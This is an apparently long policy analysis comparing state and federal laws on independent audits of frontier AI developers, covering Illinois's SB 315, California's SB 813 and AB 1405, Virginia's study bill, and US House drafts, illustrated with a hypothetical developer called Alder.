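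Alder's limits on notes could make it hard for an auditor to defend a disputed finding a year later, because auditors normally rely on working papers to show how they reached their conclusions. The act does not explain how to reconcile such limits with the auditing standards it invokes. However, the report must describe the information that the auditor reviewed, so the auditor could state there that Alder's conditions had prevented a proper check.

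### What the audit covers

Summaries of the act often make the audit sound broader than it is. DLA Piper (2026) called Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of AI models. Levi and colleagues described an audit of compliance with the act's obligations, as did Cooley. But the clause requires an audit of compliance with "this Section", which means section 10. That section requires a large frontier developer to:

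- publish a framework, follow it and review it every year;
- publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model;
- send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework;
- redact its published documents only for permitted reasons, and explain the redactions as far as possible.

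The rules on incident reports are in section 15, and those on whistleblowers are in section 20. If Alder failed to report a critical safety incident within the required 72 hours, the auditor would have no express duty to mention it. However, a framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to such incidents. If Alder commits in its framework to notifying the state on time, a missed report would also violate the framework, and the auditor would have to consider it.

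The auditor does not have to test a model or judge whether the framework is adequate. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with "their own standards". An auditor would therefore accept Alder's unreachable danger threshold but should flag its late biological test and missing sign-off. Scott Wisor, policy director of the nonprofit Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could follow its framework completely and still release something risky. He wants outsiders to evaluate the risks themselves and help judge when a model is ready.

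The ban on misleading statements is the provision most likely to lead to a deeper review. If Alder publicly claimed that its model gave no meaningful help with biological weapons, an auditor checking compliance with section 10 would have to consider whether the claim was misleading. Alder's test records might be enough to answer that. If they were not, the auditor would have a reasonable argument for testing the model, but no clear right to do so.

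A framework full of vague promises would make the audit much easier to pass. Earlier Illinois bills would have required the auditor to identify passages too unclear to check, but the act does not.

### The report and its readers

The auditor's report must contain seven things:

1. whether the developer has substantially complied with section 10;
2. any material deviations, with an explanation of each and recommendations for improvement;
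3. a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior staff to be responsible for compliance and given them enough power;
4. a list of the people who worked on the audit;
5. the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have;
6. the methods used and the kind of information reviewed;
7. the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

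The words "substantially" and "material" give the auditor some discretion. Publishing a framework two days late might not matter, but running a dangerous-capability test three weeks after release surely would. The assessment of internal controls has no such qualifier, so it could be the most revealing part of the report. For instance, it might show that Alder's head of safety has formal authority to block launches but learns of them only when they are publicly announced.

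The fifth item partly fills a gap in the ban on financial interests, which applies to the auditing firm but does not mention its staff. If an auditor's employee personally owned shares in Alder, the report would have to disclose this.

The developer must post a redacted copy of the audit report and a short overview of the findings on its website within 30 days of receiving the report. It must keep the full version for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. The developer makes the redactions itself after the auditor has finished, so the next year's auditor would be the first outsider able to check them.

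#### Does the state get the full report?

The developer must send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers much of the act. Cooley's summary omits the word "redacted" when it describes what the state receives. A separate provision lets both offices see the report on request, but with the developer's redactions, so it seems to add almost nothing.

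The provision made more sense in the first draft of the audit clause, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) of May 11. That draft let the state see the report on request, with redactions "only to the extent required by federal law". Eight days later, a second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) replaced those words with the developer's ordinary right to redact.

The act also exempts "any unredacted version" of an audit report in the state's possession from public records requests, along with any working papers that reach the state, although nothing in the act entitles the state to either. The exemption would keep a full report confidential if a developer handed it over voluntarily or the Attorney General obtained it in a lawsuit.

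### Penalties and protection

Only the Attorney General can sue under the act. A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Skipping the audit is a violation, and hiring an auditor with a forbidden financial interest probably is too, because the penalty applies to a failure to have an audit performed "as required". As with New York's S10373, the fine for skipping one audit would be very small compared with a covered company's revenue.

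A developer violates the law if it breaks its framework, but a bad audit result is not itself a violation. An honest report could therefore identify violations for which the Attorney General could sue. Cooley warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in litigation, and advises developers to consider how legal privilege applies, since it can keep communications with lawyers out of court. The risk of a lawsuit also gives developers a reason to prefer lenient auditors and to redact reports heavily.

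A developer can still be penalized after a favorable audit report, because the auditor checks for substantial compliance and the penalty clause has no such threshold. The size of the penalty depends on the severity of the violation.

The act sets no penalty for auditors, even those who knowingly sign a false report. SB 1047 would have allowed civil penalties for that. Laws on fraud and negligence still apply, and the developer could presumably sue its auditor for breach of contract.

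Honest auditors get little protection. As in SB 53, the act's whistleblower rules cover only the developer's own employees. A change to the state's Whistleblower Act might help an auditing firm's staff, because it forbids employers to retaliate against an employee who discloses "any violation" of the AI act in good faith, and it does not require the violation to be the employer's own. If an auditing firm fired a junior auditor for reporting Alder to the Attorney General, the auditor could probably invoke this protection, but it would not stop Alder from suing over a broken confidentiality agreement.

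### Complying through a federal regime

Section 17 allows a developer to comply with a federal regime in place of the state act. The state agency must designate on its website any federal law, regulation or guidance document that meets four conditions:

1. Its standards for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to Illinois's, or stricter.
2. It is intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the act.
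3. It requires large developers to undergo independent third-party audits under requirements substantially equivalent to Illinois's, or stricter.
4. It need not require incident reports to Illinois itself. This last item relaxes the first one, since reports to a federal body are enough.

To use this route, a developer declares its intent to the agency. Illinois then treats the developer as complying with the state act to the extent that it meets the federal standard. Falling short of that standard violates Illinois law, so the Attorney General could presumably still sue. The developer can withdraw its declaration and return to the state rules.

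The third condition requires the federal audits to cover the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and its "critical safety incident reporting", but Illinois's own audit does not directly cover incident reporting. A federal law that copied section 10(d) exactly might therefore not qualify. The agency would have to decide how much weight to give the phrase "substantially equivalent".

The May 11 draft would have accepted a federal regime with no audits. The added audit condition prevents developers from avoiding an outside audit by opting into a weaker federal disclosure rule. The White House accord of September 2026 probably would not qualify either, even though its signatories agreed to hire auditors, because it is voluntary. Section 17 differs from federal preemption, in which Congress would override the state act whether or not Illinois considered the federal rules adequate.

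### Earlier bills in Illinois and Michigan

Representative Daniel Didech, a Democrat, had proposed an annual audit in February 2025 with HB 3506, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025). The bill would have covered developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing to train a single model. A "reputable third-party auditor" would have checked whether the company followed its safety protocol, whether the protocol was clear enough to check, and whether the company had made misleading statements or improper redactions. The company would have had 90 days to publish the report.

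The Illinois Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, saying it would be "inherently problematic" to comply with and would threaten trade secrets. A House committee approved the bill 7 to 4, but it went back to the Rules Committee on April 11, 2025, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB3506*.

Didech's next bill, HB 4705, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, covered both catastrophic risk and the safety of children who use chatbots. It would have required developers to have a plan that, "if successfully implemented", would prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk, and would have barred them from releasing a model that posed such a risk. Its audit still mainly checked whether the company had complied with its own plan, but it was stronger than the enacted audit requirement in several ways. The auditor had to use at least one expert in corporate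 compliance and one in the technical safety of frontier models. The report had to address whether redactions were reasonable and whether public statements might be misleading, and the Attorney General could inspect the full report.

Representative Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced a similar bill in Michigan in June 2025. Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) would have required annual audits from January 1, 2026. It would have let the auditor redact the report before publication, so that the developer would not have sole control over what the public saw, and let the Attorney General request the full version. Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025) reported support from both parties but doubted the bill's prospects. According to LegiPlex, a committee reported the bill favorably that September, and the House referred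 it to committee again a week later.

### How SB 315 passed

SB 315, the bill that succeeded, had been in the Senate since January 2025 under the title "Business-Tech". On May 11, 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed an amendment that replaced its entire text, and the bill won final passage 16 days later. The audit clause in that first draft was close to SB 1047's. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported that at a hearing on May 13, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, objected that nothing in it would "prohibit my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor".

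Edly-Allen's second amendment, filed on May 19, answered much of that complaint.

| Subject | Draft of May 11 | Act as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest start | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Standards | Best practices | Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices |
| Auditor's competence | No requirement | Demonstrated competence |
| Financial ties | No rule | Ban in both directions, and no pay tied to results |
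| Developer's security conditions | None mentioned | Allowed |
| Deadline for publishing the report | None | 30 days after receiving it |
| What the state can see on request | Report redacted only as federal law requires | Report with the developer's redactions |

According to CNHI, the amendments were based on requests and recommendations from the state's emergency management agency, Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans. CNHI does not say who wanted each change, so it is unclear who persuaded Edly-Allen to give up the state's fuller access to reports.

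The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on May 21, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The five opponents were all Republicans, but Curran became a co-sponsor and called the bill "a bold first step" in Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the bill. Anthropic said the bill would make practices that leading companies already followed voluntarily a baseline for everyone, and its representatives attended the signing. OpenAI described its support as "reverse federalism", in which similar state laws lead to a national framework. Lawmakers estimated that Illinois, California and New York account for about 40% of the American AI market, so a developer could hardly avoid all three.

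The two companies' support suggests that they expected the audit to be manageable, though it does not show that the audit is easy to pass. Both had already published frameworks, and they would gain if less careful competitors had to meet the same standard.

### The objection that standards and auditors are missing

TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, still opposed the audit after the amendments. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told the Senate committee on May 20 that Illinois would make private firms reach "highly subjective determinations" about safety compliance without national standards or certifications. According to Tech Jack Solutions, the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that there was no standard method, no class of credentialed auditors and no agreement on what counts as evidence.

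The objection is stronger for some parts of the audit than for others. An auditor can find out whether Alder tested its model before release by comparing two dates, but two competent auditors could easily disagree about whether Alder's senior safety staff have enough power. Without shared standards, readers would also struggle to tell whether one company received a better report than another because it behaved better or because its auditor was less demanding.

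Supporters can reply that the audit duty starts late enough for the field to prepare. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start date gives the AI safety community about a year and a half to build the needed expertise and infrastructure. Wisor told WIRED, in *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, that companies might use the Big Four accounting firms or smaller research groups such as METR. The two kinds of organization could also benefit from working together, since an accounting firm could meet the competence rule by contracting with technical experts.

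The reply is only partly convincing. Guaranteed demand gives firms a reason to train staff, and the narrow scope makes the first audits more manageable than a full safety evaluation. But a later date will not produce common standards unless someone writes them. New York's S10373 would require a state office to accredit verifiers and set rules for their access, while Illinois leaves these matters to auditors and the developers who hire them. Unlike the EU's Code of Practice, Illinois also makes no exception for developers that cannot find a qualified auditor.

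Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of small AI companies, called the audit an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers. But the audit as written applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can afford lawyers, so this is a weak argument against it. His concern about companies that adapt other developers' models was stronger. The May 19 amendment included two sentences on who counts as the developer of a modified model, but the final act omits them. It is unclear whether a large company needs an audit if it lightly retrains an open model that someone else built with more than 10^26 operations.

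### Preparing for the first audits

Starting January 1, 2027, large frontier developers must have a disclosure statement on file with the state agency to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois. The agency will publish a list of the companies that have filed, which should show who will need an auditor a year later. Those companies will also share the cost of administering the act. Cities cannot add their own audit rules for frontier models because the act reserves that regulation to the state.

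Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before 2028, to find and fix problems while no one has to publish them. Cooley recommends keeping consistent records of model evaluations, safety tests and incident responses. Both steps would help the auditor as well as the company, because it is almost impossible to verify that a developer kept its promises without records.

By January 1, 2029, the agency must send the governor and the legislature its first annual report, including any changes it recommends to the act. It may have few audits to learn from by then, and perhaps none if developers hire their auditors late in 2028.

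The law could change sooner. The day after the signing, *Illinois AI oversight law enacted, but questions loom over implementation* (Miller, 2026) reported that technology lobbyists still saw uncertainty about how the law would work and planned to seek adjustments before it took effect. Legislators could then define "financial interest" or name an audit standard. They could also weaken the audit requirement before anyone has performed an audit, as California's legislature did with the clause in SB 53.

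## California's 2026 laws on who may audit AI

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, under which a state agency will designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405, which will require AI auditors to register before they sell certain audits. Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit. Illinois, by contrast, requires the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor but does not put anyone in charge of deciding which auditors are qualified.

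SB 813 originally gave developers a strong reason to volunteer for certification, which would have protected them from most injury lawsuits. The legislature weakened that protection in stages and eventually removed it.

### Where the idea came from

IVOs grew out of a proposal for "regulatory markets", in which the government chooses the outcomes it wants and licenses private organizations that compete to make companies achieve them. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* credits the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield as a key architect of the approach. Fathom promotes IVOs and sponsored SB 813. In Fathom's version, described in its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, companies opt in to verification to earn "a trusted signal and the legal clarity that comes with it".

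The appeal is that private experts can update their methods faster than a legislature can amend a law. But a verification organization depends for its business on the companies it checks. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee warned in 2025 that organizations competing for clients would be tempted to lower their standards. Fathom also had an interest in the outcome. It told the committee that only a handful of organizations, including itself, were likely to qualify.

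### One injury claim under four versions of SB 813

Suppose a pharmacy chain uses a model made by Alder, the hypothetical developer, to answer customers' questions. The model tells a customer, Lena, to take ten times the safe dose of a heart drug, and she suffers permanent injuries. Alder's engineers knew that the model sometimes misread decimal points but had postponed fixing this. A verification organization had certified the model six months earlier. Lena sues Alder and the pharmacy for negligence.

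Lena would lose to both under the March 2025 version of Senator Jerry McNerney's bill. It required the Attorney General to designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", the earlier name for IVOs, to certify models and applications. Certification at the time of the injury was a complete defense unless the defendant's misconduct was intentional, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Alder was careless but did not intend to hurt anyone, so the exception would not apply.

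The committee's staff gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but deploys the cars anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have sued the company or the developer for negligence. Staff added that the rule would discourage companies from looking for dangers in certified products, since knowing about a danger might help a plaintiff prove intent. A coalition of consumer and technology groups pointed out that the defense would apply even while the Attorney General was trying to remove the certifier's designation.

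In April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. A plaintiff could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. Lena could do this with the engineers' messages about decimal points. The presumption protected only developers, so the pharmacy would have had to defend itself without it.

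This benefit was limited because a person who sues for negligence normally has to prove carelessness anyway. The presumption would have helped Alder mainly if Lena had little evidence.

The next version, from January 2026, dropped the presumption. It also adopted the name "independent verification organization" (IVO) and moved the power to designate IVOs from the Attorney General to a new state commission, according to the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). IVOs would still have certified models, but the bill did not say what effect a certificate would have in court. Alder could probably have offered its certificate as evidence. The Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, had argued in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company followed industry standards.

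A July 2026 amendment added the current rule. If someone alleges that an AI system caused harm, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Alder could tell the jury about its audit, and Lena could reply that the auditor looked at cyberattacks and never tested doses. If the audit report had warned Alder about the decimal points, it might be her best evidence.

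Even this modest rule may not apply to anything for some time, because it depends on a standard "identified under this chapter" and the law doesn't specify when a standard counts as identified. Amendments on August 24 removed the commission and its duty to publish standards. The agency must now convene working groups for advice on identifying them. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, raised this problem in a letter on August 25.

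The Alliance also worried that companies would buy audits defensively, in case a jury held the lack of one against them. It asked for a statement that the absence of an audit cannot by itself establish negligence. The final law does not include that statement, but it provides that failing to follow a standard does not by itself create liability.

### How California will designate IVOs

The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the job to the Government Operations Agency, which would have written binding rules for auditors under SB 1047. By January 1, 2028, the agency must publish application requirements, criteria for designation, and procedures for suspending or ending one. It must consider at least whether an applicant:

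- can assess the risks of an AI system and identify the metrics and methods behind its assessment;
- employs or hires people with enough technical expertise;
- identifies and manages conflicts of interest, and makes sure that financial relationships do not affect its judgment;
- has no operational or management dependence on the company it assesses, and reaches its conclusions free of that company's control.

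An IVO may charge the company "reasonable market rates", but its payment cannot depend on the results.

California's independence test resembles the one in the EU Code of Practice, except that the Code also rules out financial dependence. California requires only that financial relationships not affect the IVO's judgment. A consulting firm that earned most of its income from Alder might therefore pass if it convinced the agency that its procedures kept the money from influencing its work.

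Applicants must also submit the benchmarks, technologies and methods they propose to use. The Business Software Alliance complained that the law does not require minimum experience, recognized accreditation or independent validation of those methods. The agency could add such requirements, and probably should, since customers may treat a state designation as proof of quality.

The agency's procedures for suspending or ending a designation must cover six problems:

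1. failure to follow appropriate standards;
2. material misrepresentations in an application, audit report or required disclosure;
3. conflicts of interest that impair independence;
4. inadequate documentation;
5. conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence;
6. lapses in cybersecurity.

Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report summarizes its standards and methods and describes any changes to its application information, or to governance policies or funding that bear on its independence. It does not have to list the IVO's clients or findings, so legislators might not learn from it that an IVO had approved every model it examined.

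#### What a designation is worth

SB 813 expressly does not require anyone who develops, deploys or operates an AI system to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. It also does not reserve any work for IVOs. The final text mainly governs how an organization earns and keeps the IVO title, although CIO Dive reported that the law "establishes how third-party verification organizations can assess AI systems".

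The title could still be useful outside California. Illinois requires its auditors to have "demonstrated competence", and a developer could cite a California designation as evidence. But the Illinois audit duty begins on January 1, 2028, which is also California's deadline for publishing its criteria, so the first Illinois auditors may not have a designation yet.

The law is also unclear on whether an organization that only tests models can become an IVO. It defines an IVO as a type of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who audits the controls a company needs to comply with state law. But under another provision, an IVO need not audit legal compliance to register. A laboratory that tests whether models can help with biological weapons would want the agency to settle this before applying.

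### AB 1405 and the auditor registry

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, applies to more auditors than SB 813 and is stricter in making registration mandatory. The Government Operations Agency must open a public registry by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may "offer, sell, or conduct" a covered AI audit without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

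Auditors must give the agency their contact details, their certifications, the California laws under which they conduct audits, and a description of their services of no more than 500 words. They must also submit a standard operating procedure that cites the standards they use and explains the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods. They have 90 days to report material changes. The agency publishes this information and gives each auditor a number, which the auditor must include in its advertisements.

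Registration does not involve an examination. The people assigned to an audit must together have the knowledge and skills to do it competently, but the agency has no duty to check this beforehand. This difference between a registered auditor and a designated IVO matters to customers.

#### Independence and the missing year

A registered auditor cannot take on an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. This rule is broader than the Illinois ban on an undefined "financial interest". AB 1405 allows reasonable payment for the audit. It does not mention fees that depend on the result, but the rule would probably bar them.

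Auditors also cannot evaluate their own work. If a firm had designed Alder's approval process for new models, it could not later audit that process.

Earlier versions of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after an audit. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes the ban as a way to prevent collusion. The final act only bars the people conducting an audit from seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job while they are taking part in the audit, so someone could finish a favorable audit of a company and apply to work there days later.

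The act does keep a 12-month gap for people who move from an AI company to an auditing firm. The firm cannot assign someone to audit a company if that person worked there in the past year with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Alder's former head of safety therefore could not audit her own decisions within a year of leaving, but the rule does not cover an auditor who hopes to be hired by Alder. The agency can adopt further professional standards on independence, so it might be able to restore the longer gap.

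#### Reports, complaints and penalties

The audit report must cover the audit's scope and results, whether the company followed its internal safety protocols within that scope, and, where appropriate, ways to fix any deficiencies. The auditor must also describe anything within the scope that it did not assess and any material gaps in its evidence or access. For example, if Alder refused to show its testing records, the auditor would have to disclose that in the report.

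The auditor gives the report only to the company, and AB 1405 does not require either of them to publish it or send it to the state. The auditor must keep the report and supporting documents for ten years, and the agency can obtain information it reasonably needs to investigate a complaint. Illinois, by contrast, requires the developer to publish at least an overview of the findings.

Any person can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. Auditors may not prevent their employees from reporting it to the agency, the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or retaliate against them for doing so. This protection covers violations by the auditor, so a junior auditor who revealed that her firm had lied about its independence would be protected. If she revealed that Alder had ignored a dangerous test result, AB 1405 would protect her only if the information also indicated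 wrongdoing by her own firm.

A violation can lead to removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General or another authority. The agency must first give the auditor written notice and a reasonable chance to correct the problem or contest the removal. AB 1405 sets no fines, but removal would be a serious penalty for a firm that relied on covered audits for its income. The act does not specify a penalty for someone who never registers, though the Attorney General could probably sue that person under California's general law against unlawful business practices.

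The 2025 version also prohibited auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report. The final act does not expressly prohibit this, but an auditor who did so would violate the duty to report findings with objective and impartial judgment.

#### Licensed accountants

Licensed accountants and accounting firms must still register, but they can satisfy the rules on reports and independence by following their profession's standards, including California's accountancy law and the ethics code and attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Their reports must still cover the subjects AB 1405 requires. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has violated the act, the California Board of Accountancy investigates and reports back.

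This responds to the Board's 2025 warning about overlapping regulation and inconsistent audits. Using rules that accountants already know also makes sense, especially on conflicts of interest. However, the accountants' route also replaces the act's requirement for a team with suitable specialized skills. Accountants have their own duty of competence, but their profession has far more experience applying it to financial records than to tests for biological weapons.

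### What the registry covers without an audit mandate

The 2025 version of AB 1405 defined a "covered audit" as one required by state statute. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted that no such requirement existed, so the registry would have applied to no audits until the legislature passed one. The final definition is broader and covers any audit, required or voluntary, of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company uses for an AI model and needs in order to comply with state law.

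SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow their published frameworks, so auditors already have something to check. The definition is harder to apply to tests of a model.

| Work done in 2029 | Is it a covered AI audit? |
|---|---|
| A firm checks whether Alder followed its framework, as SB 53 requires | Yes |
| Virologists measure what Alder's model knows with its safety filter off | Probably not |
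| The same virologists check whether the filter works as Alder's framework promises | Possibly |
| An auditor checks Alder's compliance with the Illinois act only | Probably not |
| A firm checks whether a chatbot company has the suicide-response protocol that California requires | Yes |

The third case is difficult because the filter is a system that Alder uses to keep a legally binding promise. An evaluator such as METR might register to be safe, even if it thinks of its work as research. In the fourth case, the act does not define "state law", but auditors have to list the California laws they work under, which suggests the term means California law.

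The ban could also reach further than legislators presumably intended. It applies to any "person" who conducts a covered audit, and the definition of such an audit does not require an outside auditor. Read literally, the ban might stop Alder's own compliance staff from auditing the company, because they could never satisfy the independence rules. A court would probably avoid that result, since the act defines an AI auditor as someone who works on behalf of a third party. The agency can adopt regulations to clarify this and has two years to do so.

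For now, the registry mostly regulates voluntary audits, so a developer can avoid the rules by not having one. But if California later mandated frontier audits, the state would already have a list of auditors and basic rules for their conduct.

### Should the auditors or the mandate come first?

Supporters wanted to build the AI auditing profession before requiring anyone to use auditors. By July 2026, legislators had removed audit requirements from bills on frontier models, health care AI and companion chatbots. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis for a July 1 hearing, concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit, what standards they must follow, and how they are held accountable.

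Its evidence was a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups. They argued that independent auditors needed credentials, clear standards, a duty of confidentiality and consequences for misconduct, and called the existing field "virtually non-existent". But they were writing to oppose AB 1405, the bill meant to establish some of those requirements, so I doubt that better rules for auditors would be enough to win their support for a mandate.

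The Chamber's representative, Laura Bennett, told legislators that AB 1405 was "premature" and that a registry without clear standards would "promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality", according to Citizen Portal. On SB 813, the Chamber doubted that a seven-member commission could have enough expertise to oversee standards for fields as different as medicine and transportation. It also asked whether the commission's standards would be advisory or in effect binding. The August amendments resolved both complaints by removing the commission, but they left the law with less detail on what makes a good audit.

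The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected that the state should decide which uses of AI need outside verification before creating a class of official verifiers. It also preferred international standards to Californian ones. OpenAI later endorsed mandatory audits in Congress, so the alliance's opposition in California does not show that every member objected to audits as such.

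The debate was partly circular, because opponents resisted audit mandates on the grounds that there were too few qualified auditors, and resisted a system for recognizing auditors on the grounds that there was no mandate. Starting with the recognition system seems sensible now that Illinois has a mandate. But auditors may not invest much in meeting California's criteria if few companies want to pay for audits by recognized auditors.

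Potential AI auditors and those who might regulate them were also divided. Eticas, a firm that audits algorithms, supported SB 813, while the Board of Accountancy had doubts about AB 1405. Rob Eleveld of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, compared registered AI auditors to the accountants whose work lets businesses rely on each other's financial statements. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, argued that a registry would help companies that had never bought an AI audit find an auditor.

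Fathom had argued in January that IVOs would follow successful models such as the private board that writes American accounting standards and the LEED certificates for green buildings. That comparison fits the final law less well, because LEED offers builders a recognized certificate and SB 813 no longer mentions certifying AI models. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) quotes both sides, including TechNet's complaint that the bill lacked "clear incentives". The final law has even fewer incentives than the version TechNet criticized.

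Removing the more ambitious provisions probably helped SB 813 pass. The Senate approved an earlier version 31 to 7 and accepted the final amendments 37 to 0. Sen. Jerry McNerney called the result a "landmark law" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

### What the two laws may cost

The Government Operations Agency estimated that AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The money would pay for a website, staff, and complaint handling. The estimate was for the bill's July 2025 version, which covered fewer audits but would have started two years sooner.

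Registration fees can cover no more than the reasonable cost of running the program. If 50 auditors split an annual cost of $5 million equally, each would pay $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford that, but a small research group might leave the market. The agency could set lower fees if the legislature paid the difference.

No comparable figure exists for the final SB 813. Legislative analysts had expected "potentially significant" costs for the Attorney General's office to designate organizations, and extra court costs from arguments over the presumption of reasonable care. They estimated that a day in court costs about $10,500. The legislature later removed the provisions behind both estimates. The final law does not give the agency a way to charge IVOs for its work.

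### Virginia's study

Virginia acted on IVOs before California did, but its law only orders a study. As introduced, the bill would have let organizations apply to the Virginia Information Technologies Agency for an IVO license, according to VPAP's *SB384* (2026). Legislators instead directed the Joint Commission on Technology and Science, a legislative body, to examine whether such a system would work. Fathom (2026) announced on April 13, 2026, that Governor Abigail Spanberger had signed the bill, and reported votes of 84 to 14 and 40 to 0.

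The law, printed in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), requires the commission to consider the risks of AI systems used in the state, whether those risks are measurable, and what existing standards and other states' practices offer. It must also estimate the cost. If the commission favors an IVO system, it must consider whether licensing is feasible and which agency could run it. The commission's report was due on November 1, 2026.

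Virginia therefore postponed deciding whether the state should recognize verification organizations at all, which California had already decided. Before deciding who should be licensed to assess the risks, Virginia also asked whether anyone can measure them. California's agency must set its criteria by 2028, even if the working groups find that the available measurements are poor.

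## Bills in the US Congress to require independent audits

Two proposals in Congress would require the largest AI developers to hire independent auditors. The Great American AI Act was released as a discussion draft in June 2026, and the FRONTIER Act was introduced as a bill in July. The same six House members support both. The proposals rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), the private assessors that California will designate but does not require anyone to use. They would also stop states from enforcing some of their laws on frontier AI, probably including the Illinois audit requirement.

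### The Great American AI Act draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) on June 4, eight days after the Illinois legislature passed its audit bill. The draft is 269 pages long, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), though most of them deal with other subjects, such as job training and cybersecurity. Its audit requirement would apply to large frontier developers, with the same $500 million revenue threshold as the state laws.

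#### The licensing test

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, would license the IVOs. An applicant would submit a plan for judging developers' safety measures, checking their compliance, prescribing fixes and keeping its methods up to date. Before granting a license, CAISI's director would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate to ensure "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" in the models it would audit.

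The first finding is stricter than California's test, which concerns independence only from the company being assessed. But AI developers would pay the IVOs, so no IVO could be completely independent of the industry. CAISI would have to decide how much dependence is too much, and IVOs would have to report where their money comes from.

The second finding depends on a cost-benefit test, under which mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. Suppose a new model from Alder, the hypothetical developer, is expected to bring benefits worth $20 billion but adds a 0.1% chance of an engineered pandemic that kills a million people. If an assessor values each life at $10 million, the expected loss is 0.001 × 1,000,000 × $10 million, or $10 billion, and the model passes. If the chance is 0.3%, the expected loss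 is $30 billion and the model fails. I doubt anyone can estimate such a probability to within a factor of three, so two competent IVOs could easily disagree. The draft also does not specify how to value a life or whose benefits count.

#### What the IVO would examine

A large developer would have to hire an IVO within a year of enactment, and twice a year after that. The IVO would check whether the company had complied with the act, including its rules on incident reports, which the Illinois audit covers only indirectly. It would also judge whether the company's frontier AI framework and safeguards were adequate. It could therefore reject Alder's unreachable danger threshold, which an Illinois auditor would have to accept.

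The developer would have to give the IVO unredacted materials and access to staff and systems. The developer could impose security rules if they were narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO's report would have to describe any material limits on its access. The report would go to CAISI. The audit provisions do not require anyone to publish it, though CAISI would periodically summarize findings across companies.

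The Commerce Department could take up to five months to establish CAISI in law and appoint its director, which would leave only about seven months to write the rules and license the first IVOs. Unless Congress renewed it, the audit section would expire three years after enactment, so audits would be mandatory for at most two years.

#### Control of the IVOs, and what developers gain

CAISI could see an IVO's full report and supporting materials, and could order an extra audit to reproduce its findings. It would have to revoke an IVO's license if, for example, the IVO lost its independence, its methods became obsolete, or a model it had verified failed the cost-benefit test. The draft makes no exception for an IVO that had warned the developer about the problem.

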